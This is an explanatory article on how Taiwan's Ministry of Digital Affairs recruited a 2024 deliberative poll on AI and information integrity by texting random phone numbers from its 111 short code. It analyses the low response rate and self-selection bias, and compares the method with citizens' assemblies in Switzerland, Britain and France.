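# Taiwan's 2024 civic lottery by text message for public deliberation on AI and information integrity

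## What happened in March 2024, and who organised it

On Saturday 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon in online video groups discussing how large platforms should deal with falsehoods made with artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them were chosen by lottery. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, the government's short code for official messages. It received 1,760 valid replies, from which the organisers drew participants, aiming for a group that matched the national population. They sorted the participants into 44 groups of about ten, with 32 groups of general citizens and 12 of digital practitioners, the ministry's term for people who work in digital industries. These figures come from the ministry's official report on the event, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative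 Assembly*.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A civic lottery, or sortition, chooses participants by lot to consider a public question. It resembles jury selection, except that people are free to decline. Organisers usually select participants in two stages. They first invite many more people at random than they have room for, because most will not answer. Those who accept are more likely than the rest to have free time, feel at ease among strangers and already care about the subject. To reduce this self-selection bias, the organisers ask volunteers for a few details, such as age, sex and home region, and hold a second draw in which each category's share of the seats equals its share of the population. If people over 60 make up 30 per cent of adults, they get 30 per cent of the places, however many of them volunteered. This step, called stratified selection, corrects only the imbalances that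 the organisers measure. A group can match the country by age and region and still contain unusually many people who follow technology or trust the government.

A mini-public is a small group, chosen to resemble a population, that discusses a public question on its behalf. It rarely has the power to decide anything, but it is meant to show politicians what the wider public might conclude, given the same time and information. Tang made this case to British officials in May 2024, in a meeting transcribed in SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024). Tang argued that because the participants were statistically representative, legislators and fellow ministers could read a large majority among them as support in the country. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the participants resembled the population.

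The March 2024 event was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. A deliberative poll mainly produces before-and-after figures, whereas members of a citizens' assembly usually meet for longer and write recommendations together. The ministry nevertheless called the event a "citizens' deliberative assembly" and counted it among its alignment assemblies. The term "alignment assembly" comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and covers any process in which members of the public say how companies and governments should build or govern AI. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in line with human aims. The ministry's earlier alignment assemblies had relied on open online voting and workshops for volunteers.

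### Scam advertisements, an election and a withdrawn bill

In December 2023 Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau warned of a rise in social-media advertisements that used photographs of prominent people to sell fake stock investments. The people pictured included a publisher of business magazines, two hosts of financial television programmes and the wife of chipmaker TSMC's founder (Taipei Times, 2023). Victims typically saw small returns at first, paid in much larger sums and then found that the sellers had vanished. Investment fraud made up 31.13 per cent of fraud cases in 2023, according to police figures in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Too good to be true*. Officials later put the number of fake celebrity advertisements in May 2024 at more than 30,000 a week (Taipei Times, 2025).

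Not all of this was AI's doing. The police warning concerned photographs, which anyone can copy. Tang's argument, in PDIS's *AI against AI*, was that AI had made an old trade cheaper: organised fraudsters used to work through live calls, one victim at a time, and a caller who posed as a celebrity might have needed training. (PDIS, the Public Digital Innovation Space, was Tang's earlier team in government.)

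The same tools had also been used for politics in the presidential election of January 2024. On election day, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-1376, and ties to the Chinese Communist Party, posted audio in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics maker Foxconn, appeared to endorse a candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and had said no such thing. Microsoft wrote in *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) that it had never before seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube acted before many people had heard the clips, and Microsoft (2024) headed its fuller account "AI surges (but fails to sway)". In April 2024, Tang told AI companies that Taiwan had countered the attacks well and that other countries with elections that year had more to fear (*Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity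 alignment assembly*, a transcript published by the ministry).

Taiwan had recently tried to write a law that would let the state act against harmful content. In June 2022 the National Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, proposed a Digital Intermediary Services Act, modelled partly on the European Union's Digital Services Act. Lin and Yang, two lawyers who had opposed the act, explain in *The Shared Challenge of Regulating Online Platforms* that government agencies could have asked a court to order a platform to remove or restrict illegal content, and could have made the platform mark the disputed material as possibly untrue while the court considered the request. In an emergency the court would have had 48 hours to rule, according to Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Participatory Plans for Platform Governance* (2023).

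Some clauses in the bill were similar to measures the ministry took up two years later. The bill would have required platforms to disclose who their advertisers were, and created a body to bring civic groups, companies and officials together to write codes of conduct. But most of the debate was about the removal orders. Opposition leaders compared the bill to the censorship of Taiwan's authoritarian era, and social-media users shared a mock notice saying their comment had been deleted under the act. In one survey that Lin and Yang cite, 57.1 per cent of respondents opposed the bill's approach to illegal online information and 27.7 per cent supported it.

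The regulator backed down before the bill reached the legislature. In September 2022 its spokesman said the draft was "back to square one" (Taipei Times, 2022). That December, amid speculation that the bill had hurt the ruling party in local elections, its chairman told legislators he would not push it in 2023 without public consensus (Taipei Times, 2022).

The Ministry of Digital Affairs had not written that bill, but it faced the same suspicion of state power over speech. Tang (2026) later described censorship as the easy response to the scam advertisements, but said it would have replaced one problem with another. In the conversation with British officials, Tang said legislators had been asking whether people trusted the ministry to hold Facebook to account, and whether citizens backed its measures against fraud. The organisers therefore measured participants' trust in the ministry before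 and after the discussion, to learn whether they would accept a state with "slightly more power than before". The regulator had dropped its bill for lack of public consensus, and the ministry was looking for evidence of consensus before it asked for new powers.

The agenda in March 2024 was wider and vaguer than Tang's later account, in which scam advertisements led directly to the text messages. Participants first discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves more strictly or the government should supervise them more closely. They then discussed how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it and to raise standards for it. Information integrity means that people can get accurate, reliable information and know where it came from. None of the four topics mentions fraud or advertising. The ministry's introduction mentions forged videos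 of celebrity press conferences, but also face-swapped photographs and fake government press releases, and its stated aim was to help set standards for evaluating AI systems.

The ministry was already considering digital signatures for advertisers before the groups met. In a recorded speech for the Summit for Democracy in Seoul on 18 March, five days before the event, Tang listed the measures on which the ministry was consulting citizens. The summary in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Tang was Invited to Deliver a Speech* includes digital signatures for advertisers among the measures.

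### The organisers and their roles

The ministry's announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* (moda is the ministry's abbreviation), names four organisers. The Administration for Digital Industries, an agency under the ministry, commissioned the event, and the Institute of Science, Technology and Society at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied the method and the discussion platform, which it had developed with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team.

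The fourth organiser was the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large Taiwanese research body. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu 2024), an entry in the case database Participedia, lists it among the commissioning bodies. The institute had an interest in the result because in December 2023 it and the ministry had set up the AI Product and System Evaluation Center, which tests language models, and the ministry wanted public opinion to inform the centre's criteria.

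The university's team did most of the practical work. It wrote the briefing manual, which gave arguments for and against each proposal, and seven scholars and experts met on 6 February to advise on it. The team also made two short introductory videos and analysed the questionnaires. It had already run two national deliberative polls with Stanford, one on reaching net-zero emissions and one on responsible AI. The ministry dates these polls to 2021 and 2022, while Liu dates them to 2022 and 2023.

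The role of the Collective Intelligence Project is easy to overstate. Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in August 2022 to give the public a say in the development of new technologies. Tang dates the joint launch of the alignment assemblies to the March 2023 Summit for Democracy. The ministry announced the formal partnership on 25 May in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023). The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were also partners of the Project.

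The Collective Intelligence Project supplied a framework and a name for the March 2024 event, and there is no sign that it did more. Its annual review, *2024*, says the ministry took "our methodology further" and refers to "Their nationwide Alignment Assembly". It claims no part in recruiting the participants, running the groups or analysing the answers. The ministry's announcement mentions the Project only as a partner since 2023, and the short notice from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, does not mention it. "Methodology" also overstates the Project's contribution, since the procedure on the day was Stanford's. Tang, the former minister, joined the Project as a senior research fellow in May 2024, so what either has written about the event since then is not an outsider's account.

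### From open workshops to a lottery

The ministry's first full round of alignment assemblies, in 2023, recruited in the opposite way. It began on Polis, a website where users vote on short statements written by other users. The software groups voters with similar answers and picks out statements with support across the groups. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. Researchers at National Chengchi University used the results to choose six themes for two workshops, one in Taipei in August and one in Tainan in September. The themes were the government's use of AI, regulation, the identification of information, open data, intellectual property, and the effects on education and human thinking.

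The workshops drew 95 people. Most were volunteers who had already contributed to the ministry's Ideathon, an online call for ideas about AI, and the rest were invited experts. Men made up 61.1 per cent, about 40 per cent were between 18 and 29, and more than 60 per cent came from digital technology or design. The ministry openly acknowledged this in *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. It said the group suited an event meant to map the issues, but advised planners of later events to consider representativeness more carefully.

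The ministry chose information integrity from six themes raised by participants in 2023, but how it became the whole agenda is less clear than later accounts suggest. Tang told the British officials that it was one of the main harms to emerge from the Ideathon round. Tang also said that delegates at the Summit for Democracy in March 2023, voting on Polis in a trial assembly with the Collective Intelligence Project, had wanted to deal with it first, reasoning that a society that cannot coordinate cannot tackle any other danger from AI. The record of the 2023 round partly supports this account. On Polis, 95 per cent of the 145 people who voted on the statement agreed that AI-generated content should carry labels for its sources, and one workshop summary called the correct identification of AI-provided information the most important issue for the future. But the same summary placed the effect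 of AI on jobs alongside it, and neither workshop's list of main concerns mentions fraud. In April 2024 Tang gave the companies further reasons, citing an international declaration on information integrity and that year's run of elections.

Tang explained the change of method with a model from design practice, in which a team first explores a problem broadly and then defines it. Volunteers and experts are useful in the first stage, when few people know what the issues are. Tang argued that by 2024 everyone could see the harm, including legislators whose faces were appearing in scam advertisements, and that more nuance would have added little to the legitimacy of the result. The ministry needed a lottery to form a group that could represent the whole population.

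The 2024 participants were far closer to a cross-section of Taiwan than the 2023 Polis users, but they had less say over what was discussed. In 2023 any Polis user could write a statement for the others to vote on. In 2024 participants worked through four topics and a set of policy options that the organisers had prepared, and they had the most freedom when each group chose two questions for the experts.

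## How the text-message invitation worked

The organisers wanted to reach people who would not have answered an open call about AI. Each of the 200,000 texts linked to an online form where recipients could register for the draw.

### Why the sender's number mattered

In Taiwan in early 2024, an unexpected text with a link looked like fraud. President Tsai Ing-wen said the government had intercepted more than 6.89 million fraudulent texts in the first nine months of 2023, the Taipei Times reported. Fraudsters often posed as public bodies. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【詐騙】簡訊搭配網址稱「台灣電力股份有限公司」* (2024) exposed a fake electricity bill and lists other fakes in the name of the water company, the motorway toll operator and the vehicle licensing office. The fake bill carried a link, which the power company believed was meant to collect personal details or card numbers.

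An ordinary text gives the recipient little proof of who sent it. A short code is a number of a few digits that telecoms operators reserve for one sender. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *President Tsai launches 111 Government SMS Platform*, Taiwan's cabinet approved the short code 111 for official use, and the ministry arranged with the major operators that only agencies on its platform could send from it. An agency gives the platform a message and a list of phone numbers, the operators deliver the texts, and each phone shows 111 as the sender. Tang pointed out in FTV News' *Government launches ‘111’ text messaging platform* (2023) that a text from abroad shows a much longer number with a country prefix. The lottery used this existing system, and the government had already paid NT$12 million for its first phase.

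Tsai launched the platform on 24 October 2023, five months before the event. The government wanted to change what people assumed about official-looking texts. Tang explained that all agencies would use one number from 1 January, so people could treat supposed government messages from any other number as fake.

The changeover was still at an early stage when the invitations went out. By the end of January 2024, 24 agencies had sent 4.32 million messages from 111, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The 111 Government SMS Platform Sent Out Over 4 Million Messages*. Most were about everyday matters such as utility bills, overdue taxes, fines and pensions. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so most had probably never received a text from 111, and many who had would have associated the number with money they owed.

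Tang's claim that the short code "cannot be faked" proved too strong. In November 2024 a warning recorded in Cofacts' *短號碼簡訊被詐騙集團破解了* claimed that fraudsters had cracked the government's short number. Cofacts is a Taiwanese site where volunteers check suspicious messages that people submit. The Ministry of Digital Affairs replied that nobody had hacked its platform and that operators blocked texts with a forged 111, but it promised to look for another technique. The volunteer who answered on Cofacts suggested that the fraudsters had used fake base stations, which imitate a mobile mast and send texts to nearby phones without passing through an operator. In June 2025 the ministry began to open every 111 text with the last three digits of the recipient's number and the agency's name, as it announced in *111 Government-Exclusive Shortcode Messages Further Upgraded*. The suspected fakes appeared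 eight months after the lottery, so they are not evidence against the invitation itself, but the organisers of a later lottery could not rely on the number alone.

Nobody knows how many extra replies the 111 short code brought in. In its official report, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs listed the use of 111 first among the event's innovations and wrote that it increased confidence in government information, but reported no test of that claim. The obvious test would have been to send some invitations from an ordinary number and compare the replies, but the ministry's policy of using only 111 would have ruled that out.

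### How the organisers chose the numbers

Liu describes the 200,000 numbers as "randomly generated", but does not explain how. The best clue is Tang's remark, in the conversation with British officials on SayIt, that the texts went to 170,000 numbers "successfully". That is 85 per cent of the messages sent, which is far too many if the organisers drew numbers without knowing which were in use.

Taiwanese mobile numbers have ten digits and begin with 09, which allows 100 million combinations. Taiwan has roughly 30 million active mobile subscriptions. If the organisers had picked at random from all the combinations, only about 30 per cent of their numbers would have been in use, and about 60,000 of the 200,000 texts would have arrived. Chance would shift that result by only a few hundred messages, so it cannot explain the gap between 60,000 and 170,000. To reach 170,000 phones this way, the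 organisers would have needed about 570,000 numbers.

They must therefore have started from a pool in which at least 85 per cent of the numbers were live. Survey researchers often take the blocks of numbers that a regulator has assigned to operators and randomise only the final digits. This avoids unassigned numbers, but many numbers within a block can still be idle, so 85 per cent would require unusually full blocks. Alternatively, an operator or survey firm could have removed the idle numbers before the draw, or drawn from a list of subscribers.

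Removing dead numbers would not bias the sample, since every live number keeps the same chance of selection. Choosing only the fullest blocks could favour customers of some operators over others. Using a list of people who had already given an agency their number would be worse, because it would leave out everyone else. However, that method would contradict Liu's description and Tang's statement that the ministry used "just random numbers".

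Tang's figure for delivered messages is uncertain. The day before the event, Tang had instead said "we actually sent 170,000 SMS", so the organisers may have discarded 30,000 numbers before sending anything. In that case, the share of texts that arrived is unknown. "Successfully" could also mean that the operators accepted the messages, which does not prove that they reached anyone's screen. The ministry's report gives only the figure of 200,000, so a response rate based on messages delivered depends on Tang's remarks.

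The Ministry of Digital Affairs' current rules for the platform, *政府 111專屬短碼簡訊平臺管理及使用說明*, let agencies look up their sending records for three months and download copies. The rules are later than the lottery, but the ministry probably had the same records in 2024 and could have published a delivery count. In the official report, it called its random sampling "publicly transparent" without explaining where the phone numbers came from or how many texts arrived.

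### The wording of the invitation

Somebody submitted the text message to Cofacts, which has kept a copy. In translation, it announced that the ministry and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University were holding an "online citizens' deliberative assembly" on the afternoon of 23 March, on "using AI to promote information reliability". It invited recipients to register by filling in a form, and ended with a short link on gov.tw, the government's internet domain. In place of the word for "reliability", the title on the ministry's event page used the Chinese word that the ministry usually translates as "integrity".

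The message is just over 60 characters long. A single text in Chinese holds 70, and operators commonly split longer texts and charge for two messages, so the ministry had little room for explanation. It did not tell recipients that it had picked their numbers at random, that a second draw would follow or that they needed no knowledge of AI. Organisers who invite people by letter can explain all of this, and the explanation matters most to people who assume that such events are not meant for them.

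The Cofacts volunteer judged the message very likely to be genuine because it came from 111, the link was on a government domain and the ministry had a public page about the event. The volunteer also advised readers who were unsure not to click the link, and suggested searching for the event by name. The sender's number had not convinced everyone, although one submission cannot show how many recipients had doubts. The number is also lost when somebody copies the text into a chat, which leaves only the wording and the link.

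Recipients who were wary of the message were following standard advice. Taiwan FactCheck Center told people not to click directly on links in texts that appeared to come from the government. It explained that the power company's real reminders quote the customer's account number and address and contain no link. The lottery's organisers could not do the same, because they had only random phone numbers without names, and they needed a link because 111 apparently could not receive replies. Under the current rules, the platform cannot receive texts and agencies may not ask for replies.

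Recipients who checked the link before clicking would have seen a government domain, but it opened a form on SurveyCake, a commercial survey service. The organisers must have used the form to ask about sex, age, place of residence and work, since they later sorted volunteers by these details.

Soon after the event, officials described the invitation in terms similar to its surviving text. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote in 2024 that it had sent random messages "inviting citizens to participate". In the April 2024 meeting with AI companies, a record of which the ministry published, Tang spoke of sending "a survey" to 200,000 people.

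In later accounts, Tang recast the invitation as a question. In 2025 Tang said the texts had asked "one simple question", which was how people felt about the new challenge to information integrity and what "we" should do about it. In another version, the question was "What should we do together about deepfake fraud?" Tang also gave different numbers of volunteers: "dozens" in the version about fraud, "thousands" in the 2025 account, and one or two thousand elsewhere. The ministry counted 1,760 valid replies.

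The text on Cofacts contains no question and does not mention fraud. Tang may have been summarising the form, which could have included a question about what to do, but the ministry's report does not describe any ideas being collected at sign-up. The difference matters because an open question would have let the public help set the agenda, which the organisers had already chosen.

Receiving the text gave a person only the chance to apply. Most recipients did not apply, and those who did still had to be selected in the second draw. Tang has also called the process a "lottocracy", in which anyone selected by lottery to receive the text becomes a representative, "like a juror", but this description omits those steps.

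### Who could receive a text

The lottery drew phone numbers at random. If the texts reached 170,000 of roughly 30 million active numbers, each number had about a 1 in 180 chance of receiving one. Taiwan has more mobile subscriptions than residents, so many people have two or more numbers, and someone with two was twice as likely to be invited as someone with one. Survey researchers usually correct for this by asking respondents how many numbers they use and giving less weight to those who use several. The ministry's report mentions adjustments for sex, age and region, but none for the number of phones.

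People without a mobile phone could not receive the invitation. Others had a basic phone that could receive the text but not open the form, or relied on a relative to deal with unfamiliar messages. These groups are likely to be older than average. The organisers could still fill the seats reserved for older people, but only with those comfortable enough with a phone to register.

The organisers could not tell from a phone number whether its user was an adult or a child, because children's phones are often registered in a parent's name. The text message included no minimum age. The youngest age group in the ministry's figures starts at 19, so the organisers probably excluded minors when they checked the forms or made the second draw, though they did not publish the rule.

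Foreign residents, including more than 700,000 migrant workers from South-East Asia, could also have received the text. The surviving copy is only in Chinese, which many of them would not have been able to read. The organisers matched their sample to population figures from the Ministry of the Interior, whose household register covers citizens. The ministry did not explain whether a foreign resident who registered could take part. Tang called the group a microcosm of the Taiwanese population, a description that probably left out foreign residents.

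Company lines add a smaller distortion. A work phone usually has one user, who may also own a private phone and so have two chances of being invited. Other company SIM cards are in card terminals, alarms and vehicle trackers, so some of the 170,000 messages may not have been read by anyone.

### The same form, open to anyone

The Cofacts volunteer found that the ministry's public event page linked to the same SurveyCake questionnaire as the text message. Anyone who came across the page could apparently register without having received a text.

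The organisers also planned to recruit about 50 digital practitioners through purposive sampling, which means choosing people for a particular characteristic instead of drawing them by lot. According to the official report, the organisers themselves sent the same questionnaire link to digital and news media companies or shared it on online social networks. An invitation on a social network can easily reach people it was not meant for.

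Recipients could probably forward the text's own link as well, because the organisers almost certainly sent everyone the same one. The link in the copy on Cofacts ends in a three-character code. Upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits allow 238,328 such codes, so a personal link for each of 200,000 recipients would have used up most of them, on a service that many agencies share.

They could still have separated the entries by matching the phone numbers on the forms against the list of numbers they had texted, or by making a separate copy of the form for each channel. The ministry's report describes no such check. It presents all 1,760 valid replies as the result of the texts, although "valid" may mean that somebody had removed uninvited entries.

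Digital practitioners sent 573 of the 1,760 valid replies. If all of them had come through companies and social networks, the texts would have produced only 1,187 valid replies. Some practitioners must have received texts, but ordinary citizens could also have entered through the event page, so the true number could still be lower than 1,187. The organisers had planned five groups of practitioners and ended up with 12, and the ministry did not explain whether the extra people came from the lottery or from the other channels.

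Uninvited entries matter little for the practitioners' groups, because the organisers had always meant to recruit some practitioners directly. They matter more for the 32 groups of general citizens. The texts at least went to people chosen at random, whereas someone who found the event page was probably already following the ministry or looking for news about AI. The second draw would not have corrected for that interest. The confusion shows in Liu's Participedia entry, which classifies the event as "Open to All" but gives "Random Sample" as the recruitment method.

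The Cofacts volunteer used the public page as evidence that the text was genuine. The ministry could have kept this benefit by describing the event on the page without linking to the form, or by putting a one-time registration code in each text.

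## Who replied, and what a one per cent response rate means

About one text in a hundred brought a valid reply, and possibly fewer. The exact response rate is unclear because the number of invitations and the number of valid replies to them are both in doubt. If the texts produced all 1,760 valid replies, the rate was 0.88 per cent of the 200,000 messages sent, or 1.04 per cent of the 170,000 that Tang said were delivered. But 573 of the replies came from digital practitioners, whom the organisers also approached through companies and social networks. If none of those 573 came through the texts, the other 1,187 replies give a rate of 0.59 per cent of messages sent, or 0.70 per cent of messages delivered.

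### Why the true rate is unknown

None of these four figures is a firm limit, because Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published no record of which replies came through the texts and which through other channels. The ministry also didn't say what made a reply "valid" or how many replies the organisers discarded. They presumably removed duplicate and unfinished forms, and perhaps those from minors. The ministry wrote that the organisers drew participants from respondents "willing to participate", so some of the 1,760 people who sent valid replies may have filled in the form but declined the event. In that case, the share of people who volunteered was lower than the response rate.

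The number of invitations to count is just as uncertain, even if Tang's 170,000 is a true count of deliveries. When survey researchers calculate a response rate, they usually try to exclude children's phones and SIM cards in machines, because nobody eligible could have answered. If these made up a quarter of the 170,000, the response rate among the rest would be 1.4 per cent.

On any of these readings, at least 98 of every 100 people invited did not reply. The uncertainty matters more for working out who did. Digital practitioners sent almost a third of the replies, though digital industries employ far less than a third of Taiwan's adults. If they all answered a text, they were more than four times as likely to reply as other people, even on the generous assumption that one phone user in ten worked in digital industries. If they all came through companies and social networks, their large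 share shows only where the organisers advertised. The ministry gave no breakdown of the 1,760 by age, sex or education, so digital work is the only trait on which outsiders can compare them with the population, and the mix of channels makes that comparison unreliable.

### Why a low rate is not itself a bias

Tang told the British officials, in the conversation published by SayIt, that the sampling was as rigorous as a poll, if not more so. That fairly describes the first draw, if the phones that received the text were chosen purely at random, but not the replies, because recipients decided whether to answer. At a response rate of one per cent, those decisions shaped the pool of volunteers far more than the organisers' second draw could.

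The one per cent response rate would have distorted the pool only if the people who replied held different opinions from those who did not. If every recipient had had the same one per cent chance of replying, the 1,700 or so who answered would have been a random sample of everyone who received the text. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is a little over two percentage points, and it would be the same if 2,000 people had been invited and nearly all had replied.

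Statisticians write this as a formula:

bias = Cov(p, y) ÷ p̄

Here p is a person's chance of replying, y is that person's opinion, and p̄ is the average chance of replying across the population. The bias is the average opinion of those who reply minus the average opinion of everyone. Cov stands for covariance, which measures how far p and y rise and fall together. For each person, the difference between p and p̄ is multiplied by the difference between y and its average, and the covariance is the average of these products over the whole population. It is positive if people who favour a proposal are more likely than others to reply, and zero if replying is unrelated to opinion.

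The formula holds because someone with twice the chance of replying counts twice as much, on average, in the result. The expected opinion among those who reply is therefore the average of p times y, divided by p̄, the average of p. The average of p times y equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, so dividing by p̄ gives the true average opinion plus Cov(p, y) ÷ p̄. The second term is the bias. The formula is approximate, but close when there are more than a thousand replies.

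An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose graduates make up 40 per cent of a population and 1.6 per cent of them reply to an invitation, compared with 0.4 per cent of everyone else. The overall response rate is 0.88 per cent, the same as Taiwan's, but graduates send 73 per cent of the replies. If 90 per cent of graduates and 70 per cent of the others back a proposal, support is 78 per cent in the whole population but about 84.5 per cent among those who reply.

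The formula gives the same gap. With only two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares of the population, the difference in their response rates and the difference in their support. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.2 points × 20 points, or 5.76. Dividing by the average response rate of 0.88 per cent gives a bias of about 6.5 percentage points.

If both groups became ten times as likely to reply, at 16 and 4 per cent, the overall rate would rise to 8.8 per cent. Graduates would still send 73 per cent of the replies, and the bias would still be 6.5 points, because the covariance and the average chance of replying would both have grown tenfold. If both groups instead replied at 0.88 per cent, the bias would be zero, because in this example it comes from the four-to-one ratio between the groups' reply rates.

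A low response rate puts almost no limit on how far the views of people who did not reply could change the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the people invited to a survey reply, and 85 per cent of them support a proposal. True support would be 68 per cent if everyone who stayed silent was opposed, and 88 per cent if they were all in favour. If only 0.88 per cent replied, with the same level of support among them, true support could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent. The replies alone cannot rule out either extreme, though nobody expects the truth to lie there. The organisers of a lottery with a rate like Taiwan's therefore have to argue from what is known about the people who volunteer.

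A second draw can correct some of the bias. If the organisers in the invented example gave graduates 40 per cent of the seats, measured support would return to 78 per cent. This works only if the graduates who replied think like those who did not, and the organisers balance the group by education. Taiwan's ministry matched its sample to the population by sex, age and region. In the example, that would remove only the part of the bias that comes from differences in sex, age and region between graduates and other people.

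### How the rate compares with other methods

Switzerland offers the clearest comparison. In April 2024 the universities of Zurich and Geneva began recruiting for the Citizens' Assembly 2025, a national assembly of 100 residents. They posted letters to about 22,000 named people drawn at random from the Federal Statistical Office's sampling frame, and 2,004 replied, according to Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau's *Medienmappe* (2024). That is 9.1 per cent of those people, about ten times Taiwan's rate per message sent.

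The Swiss organisers also asked for much more time. Their members had to attend three weekends and several online sessions, whereas Taiwan's participants gave up one afternoon at home, so the time required cannot explain why so few people replied in Taiwan. A letter addressed by name has room to explain the lottery and does not look like a fraudster's text. The Swiss letter also let recipients choose the assembly's topic from a list of five, and rising health costs won with more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any of these features could have raised the response, as could differences between the two countries, and their effects cannot be separated with a single comparison.

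In Britain, organisers usually write to addresses instead of named people. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?* describes 7,000 letters sent across England to fill 34 places on a jury about assisted dying. Any adult at one of the addresses could register. If the average household has two adults, 7,000 letters go to about 14,000 people, so a response rate based on letters is twice as high as one based on people.

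British organisers tend to announce how many letters they will send and how many places they have to fill, so the number of letters per place can be calculated. The Nuffield Council sent 206 letters for each place. Climate Assembly UK, which advised on how the country should reach net-zero emissions, sent 30,000 letters in November 2019 for 110 places, or 273 each. In June 2025 the watchdog that sets the pay of members of parliament planned to send 10,000 letters for a forum of about 25 people, or about 400 each (Mason, 2025, *MPs' pay Public asked to put a value on democracy*). Taiwan's ministry sent 447 texts for each person who took part, which looks close to the British figures.

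The number of invitations per place depends on how many letters the organisers send and how large a group they want, so it is not a response rate. The Swiss organisers sent 220 letters per place, about as many as the Nuffield Council, and had 20 times as many volunteers as they needed. The ratio gives only a minimum response rate. Filling 34 places from 7,000 letters requires a response of at least 0.5 per cent, and a balanced group requires several times that.

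French organisers use random phone numbers, as Taiwan's did, but call them. For the 2019 climate convention, the polling company Harris Interactive generated numbers automatically, 85 per cent of them mobile and the rest landline. The company contacted about 255,000 people in roughly a month to find 150 members, according to the Citizens' Convention on Climate. Grist, an American environmental magazine, reported that these people were "called or texted".

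That makes 1,700 contacts for each place. Only about 0.06 per cent of the people contacted became members, but this too is a poor measure of willingness. The callers were filling quotas for age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence, and once a quota was full they could not accept anyone else in that category. Bouniol (2019) reported in *The Climate Convention* that, with four days left, the target on the recruiters' whiteboard was a retired woman of 65 or over without a college education. Every call made to find her added to the 255,000, including calls to people who would gladly have joined but did not fit. A true acceptance rate would divide the number of people who agreed by the number who answered, were eligible and heard the offer.

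France still recruits this way. In May 2025 the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly that hosts the citizens' conventions, began looking for 130 people to discuss how children's days should be organised. CESE's *Lancement du tirage au sort pour la Convention citoyenne* (2025) describes calls by Harris Interactive to random phone numbers and six selection criteria, including education. The council expected to ring "thousands" of people over a month.

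Surveys that send a web link by text can report far higher response rates than Taiwan's lottery. National Taiwan University's *假訊息對社會信任的影響* describes an October 2024 survey on false information and social trust. The university's polling platform texted invitations to 14,040 people in three rounds, and 2,422 of them, or 17.3 per cent, completed the questionnaire. But all 14,040 already belonged to the university's online survey panel, so the rate excludes people who had the chance to join the panel and did not. If one in 20 had joined (an invented figure), the combined rate for joining and responding would be about 0.9 per cent, almost the same as the lottery's.

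The survey's stated margin of error, two percentage points, accounts only for chance in who was selected. It does not account for differences between panel members who answered and those who did not, or between panel members and the rest of the country. Any margin of error calculated for the lottery would have the same limitation.

Commercial panels that pay their members have a similar gap in their figures. A company typically recruits through advertisements and offers a small reward for each survey. It can count how many invited members completed a questionnaire, but not how many people saw an advertisement and ignored it, so it has no response rate for the whole population. Payment may attract people who have no interest in the subject, which would reduce one source of bias, but it may also attract people who have spare time and need small sums of money.

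The fairest comparison for the response rate of Taiwan's lottery would be a survey that texts a link to random phone numbers and calculates its rate from the number of messages delivered. Even then, people answering the survey would be agreeing to ten minutes of questions rather than an afternoon of discussion with strangers.

### Who volunteers, and why

Unlike the Taiwanese organisers, the Swiss organisers published a comparison of the population, the people who registered and the people finally chosen. The University of Zurich's *Composition* shows that more men than women registered. People with more education and people who always or often vote also registered in disproportionate numbers. The second draw took account of education and voting frequency and largely corrected both imbalances, but the assembly still had slightly too few people who had stopped at compulsory schooling and people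 who seldom take part in politics.

French recruiters met the same pattern when they telephoned people for the convention on the end of life, which ran from December 2022 to April 2023. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury, of the research centre CRÉDOC, evaluated the convention and found that the most highly educated people were the most receptive to the call. People without qualifications were the hardest to recruit, especially mothers in low-skilled jobs. Manual workers worried about money and their employers. The tight schedule put off some people over 65, and people under 25 may have felt that the subject did not concern them.

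The convention paid its members an allowance, compensated them for lost income, covered travel, meals and accommodation, and wrote to employers where necessary. Managers and professionals still held 18 per cent of the seats, against 10 per cent of the adult population, even though occupation was one of the selection criteria. Many of those contacted hesitated because the convention could only advise, and they asked what their effort would be for.

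*Why Sortition Algorithms?*, by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits for assemblies, lists common reasons for not answering a posted invitation: people are too busy, are not interested, have moved, do not feel qualified, or never get the letter because it is lost in the post. A lost letter has nothing to do with its recipient's views, so it lowers the response rate without adding to the covariance. Lack of interest and feeling unqualified do more harm, because people who feel that way about AI may well hold different opinions about how to regulate it.

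Some of these differences remain after a careful second draw. Hoibian and colleagues cite research on the members of the 2019 climate convention. Recruiters had matched the members to the population by age, sex, place of residence and occupation, but 48 per cent of them trusted other people, compared with 18 per cent of the French public. These figures imply that a trusting person was about four times as likely as anyone else to become a member. The members also seemed less favourable to redistribution and attached more importance to the environment and to voluntary associations.

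The share of trusting people was 30 percentage points higher at the convention than in the country. If trusting people were 20 points more likely than others to back a proposal (an invented figure), measured support would be six points too high. That bias is nearly as large as the one in the example about graduates. Quotas for age or region would not reveal it.

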